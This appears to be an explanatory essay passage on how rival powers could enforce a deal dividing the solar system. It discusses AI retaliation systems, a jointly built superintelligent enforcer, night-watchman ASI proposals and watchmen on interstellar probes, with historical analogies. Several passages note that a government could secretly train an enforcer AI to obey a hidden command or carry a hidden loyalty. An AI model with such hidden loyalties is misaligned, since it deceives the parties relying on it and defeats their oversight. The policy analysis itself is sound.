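Moorhouse points out that a deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. Take the case of a government that would keep its own word but would end up with 1 unit if its rival cheated. With logarithmic utility, it does better by signing than by racing at even odds if the deal has at least a 54 per cent chance of holding. The required chance rises to about 71 per cent with square-root utility and to near certainty with linear utility. So enforcement need not be perfect, but a government that is only slightly risk-averse needs it to be quite reliable.

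### Growing in step

One way to lower q is to replace a single large promise with many small ones. In the version Moorhouse describes, the powers expand in proportion to each other, and each answers a small breach with a small retaliation. He says this requires that each side can see the other's resources and capabilities, that no single breach is decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arms worked roughly like this, with satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance.

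The faster industry grows, the sooner inspectors must detect cheating. Suppose one side secretly doubles its industry twice as often as agreed, and the other takes three months to notice. By then the cheater's industry will be 19 per cent larger than its rival's if the agreed doubling time is a year, twice as large if it is three months, and eight times as large if it is one month. Limiting growth might therefore help enforcement as much as better telescopes would.

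Each side might also have to keep itself vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers would stay exposed to retaliation. Moorhouse suggests that two powers could likewise each keep a way to disable the other's capabilities. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind it. In space, each power might have to leave its collectors where the other could destroy them.

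The history of the missile treaty is less encouraging than its logic, because the stronger party left when it no longer wanted to be bound. The United States withdrew in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, when it was far stronger than Russia and wanted to build defences, and nobody could stop it. The withdrawal didn't bring American domination, because Russia kept its ability to retaliate.

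Moorhouse worries that this kind of balance is too fragile, because a power might secretly amass the technology to break away. This concern applies less to collectors, which are hard to hide in large numbers, than to a better algorithm or a new weapon. Inspectors could confirm that each side had its agreed share of sunlight and still miss an invention that would soon make the shares irrelevant.

### AIs that bind their builders

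Rivals may not believe a threat of retaliation, because once deterrence has failed, whoever made the threat may see no point in carrying it out. Moorhouse suggests giving the decision to AI systems that would retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union built a crude device of this sort, known as Dead Hand, which would have helped launch the country's remaining missiles if a nuclear strike had killed its leaders. An AI could match its response to the size of the breach, so that a few unauthorised collectors wouldn't start a war.

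A government could also give an AI the power to damage industry on the government's own side if the government broke the deal. The damage would reduce what a defector had left after success as well as after failure. If even a successful defector would be left with fewer than 5,000 units, breaking the deal would not be worthwhile at any value of q.

Each side has to trust a machine in the other's territory, and Moorhouse notes that this brings back the problem of observing capabilities in a less direct form. An inspector can watch a factory, but would find it harder to establish that an AI will carry out its instructions when its own government orders it to stand down. The government might have trained it to obey a secret command, or built a second system to disable it.

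A machine that cannot back down from a threat would also carry it out after a false alarm. In 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on the way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An AI might judge better than a tired officer, but to make the threat believable, its builders would have removed some of its ability to hold back.

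A commenter on the 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suspected that human technology already allows very strong commitments. Countries could, for instance, agree to answer a particular breach with nuclear weapons. The commenter thought they don't do so mainly because they don't know what they want to commit to. Space ownership seems a clear example, since no government has yet decided what share it would demand.

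### An enforcer that both build

Moorhouse imagines the powers jointly building an impartial military, rather than trusting each other's machines. It would be strong enough to deter either side, and the AI systems controlling it would enforce the treaty. Nobody has built a world police force like this, partly because anyone who captured a force that strong would gain enormous power. He thinks AI could remove that obstacle, because two powers that designed an enforcer together could in principle make its motives tamper-proof and easy to check. That assumes a lot of progress in understanding AI systems' motives.

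The powers would have ample resources left after building an enforcer. If it needed as many resources as either power, each would keep about 3,333 of the 10,000 units. If it had to match both together, each would keep 2,500. With logarithmic utility, either amount is far better than a race at even odds, which is worth 100 units. Timing is the harder problem, because the enforcer has to become stronger than the leader before the leader could win a fight to prevent its construction, and it has to keep growing afterwards.

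Moorhouse also considers partial mergers, in which the powers combine functions they would otherwise duplicate. European countries merged their trade policy, competition rules and in many cases their currencies, partly to make war among themselves less likely. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly, which would merge the function that matters most here.

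Mutual dependence makes leaving harder but not impossible. Britain left the European Union in 2020, at considerable cost but without armed conflict. A country with AGI might find leaving much easier, since it could rapidly rebuild whatever it had handed over to the joint institutions. Merging would restrain a leader best if the shared part were something the leader could not quickly replace, such as the factories that made its most advanced chips.

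Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether great powers could enforce a deal with stakes this high, but more hopeful than not. He expects the enforcement mechanisms to work better in combination, though he worries that the officials who would have to approve them might find them too strange and untested. A deal is easiest to agree on early, when nobody knows who will win, but the most promising means of enforcing it might exist only after AI has advanced much further.

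### A night watchman for nations

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* contains a more detailed plan for a joint enforcer. It proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a narrow job among nations, similar to that of a night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea of such a state. The author, who works on aligning AI, wrote the essay after a week at Forethought, which has not endorsed it.

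The AI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, and rival superintelligences that could overpower it. If Russia were about to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia attacked anyway, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also keep improving itself, so that other people could safely build more capable AI over time. The major powers could change its duties or retire it only by consensus. Its instructions would not name those powers, because today's major powers may not matter in a century.

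The plan is for a world in which researchers know how to align AI, but the United States and China are racing and expect superintelligence within a year or two. The major powers would first agree on a written list of duties for the AI. They would then observe its training closely enough to confirm that it followed the list and that nobody had given it a hidden loyalty. The author thinks it is reasonable to hope for a process about half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the result. If they could not trust a shared system, a Chinese night-watchman AI might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. The author leaves open what would happen if the two disagreed.

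One of the night watchman's duties would be to stop premature claims to space. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers all its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. The author argues that people today should reject such a treaty because the powers of 1700 could not speak for everyone alive now or in the future and had no idea how much they were giving up. If a country made a similar bargain today and sent out probes to settle its share, the night watchman would stop them.

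Both objections also apply, at least in part, to a deal to divide the solar system between the United States and China. A night watchman with these instructions might therefore void Moorhouse's deal instead of enforcing it. It seems better suited to enforcing a moratorium, since the essay proposes that it keep the peace while wiser people, perhaps in a future world government, decide whether to build a Dyson swarm and how to use the energy. The essay does not specify how or when parts of space would become open to claims.

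Commenters doubted that governments would accept even the narrow version. One thought no major nation would give up the right to invade as a last resort, or let an AI decide which negotiating tactics were underhanded. Another asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people. The author would accept an explicit exception for Taiwan if China insisted, which suggests that a strong country could also get an exception for its space industry by insisting.

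A different commenter doubted that the AI could be neutral. Training an AI to behave badly in one narrow way can change its behaviour much more widely, and the commenter inferred that training it to be a good night watchman would probably also give it other values. A separate comment described a council of AIs and human overseers that the world powers would appoint together. Each power would be tempted to evade the council and seek dominance, so the council would have to monitor them all constantly. The comment's author thought the council might be a step towards a sturdier arrangement but would not be stable for long.

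### A watchman on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought published a related proposal for settlements around other stars, developing an idea from the space supplement to *AI 2040*. If one settlement conquered another galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might strengthen their own defences rather than punish it. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and preventive. Under the proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent watchman, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founded.

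The watchman would prevent people from seizing others' resources, creating astronomical suffering or endangering the universe, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroyed everything in its path. It would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. It could also enforce contracts between distant settlements and perhaps collect taxes. Legitimate authorities could update its rules. It might be safe to exempt probes that are slow or can't copy themselves. But the watchmen would have to be in place before anybody launched a probe capable of winning a race, since watchmen sent later might never catch up.

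Forethought gives several reasons to hesitate about adopting the watchmen. Doing so would itself be a form of lock-in. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while a rogue settlement could get around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. If the watchmen were identical, one flaw would endanger every settlement at once. Using different designs would avoid this but raise the chance that at least one was defective. For there probably to be no failures across a million star systems in each of a billion galaxies, each watchman's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 10^15.

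Surveillance would also have to be extensive, possibly covering every large industrial facility, which some people would consider a serious loss of freedom. Forethought would not trust any current government with that power, and would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow set of rules. The watchmen might switch themselves off once expansion had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, but nobody would then be left to prevent later suffering.

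Most of the case for posting a watchman in every colony does not apply within the solar system. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. Light takes just over four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so an authority near the Earth could learn of a violation quickly. Sending a force to stop it would take much longer, so the authority might need to place some equipment near the collectors in advance, but it would not need a separate sovereign on every asteroid.

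A reader who replied to Forethought preferred to test arrangements before anyone left the solar system. People would get ten times more resources, see what went wrong, and then repeat the process. The reader estimated that reaching everyone's share of a Dyson swarm would take about nine steps. That is right starting from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but starting from today's energy use, it would take more than thirteen. The early steps would test the enforcer while its failure was still survivable, and a leader that cheated at the third step would reveal itself before it controlled the Sun.

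### Spain and Portugal's line

In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal agreed how to divide territory they had not yet explored. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* cited the treaty to argue that a ban on premature claims to space is unnecessary, because grand claims lapse when nobody can defend them. The commenter said that Spain and Portugal often renegotiated their division and that almost everyone else ignored it.

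The 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and Pope Julius II confirmed it in 1506. It did little to restrain other countries. England's king licensed John Cabot to claim new lands in 1496. The Pope could confer legitimacy but had no fleet to enforce the line, and after the Reformation the English and Dutch no longer recognised his authority.

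The record between the two signatories is more mixed. They settled several disputes by negotiation, and neither tried to take the other's whole overseas empire by force while they were rivals of comparable reach. But in 1565 Spain began to colonise the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side of a later line, and Portugal failed to dislodge it. When the Portuguese king died without an heir in 1580, Philip II of Spain claimed the throne and sent an army to secure it. A treaty about distant lands did not stop the stronger party from taking over the weaker one at home, though Philip left Portuguese officials in charge of Portugal's colonies and Portugal broke away again in 1640.

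The comparison fails in ways that matter for both objections. Spain and Portugal could not see most of what they had divided, whereas large solar collectors would be visible from across the solar system. People already living in the Americas resisted the newcomers or allied with their rivals, and Spain never had enough ships and soldiers to guard every coast. A leader with self-replicating machines could guard far more of what it took.

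Latecomers to the Americas also had much more time than latecomers to space might have. England founded its first lasting American colony in 1607, 113 years after the Treaty of Tordesillas, and still found plenty of land to take. A space industry that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.
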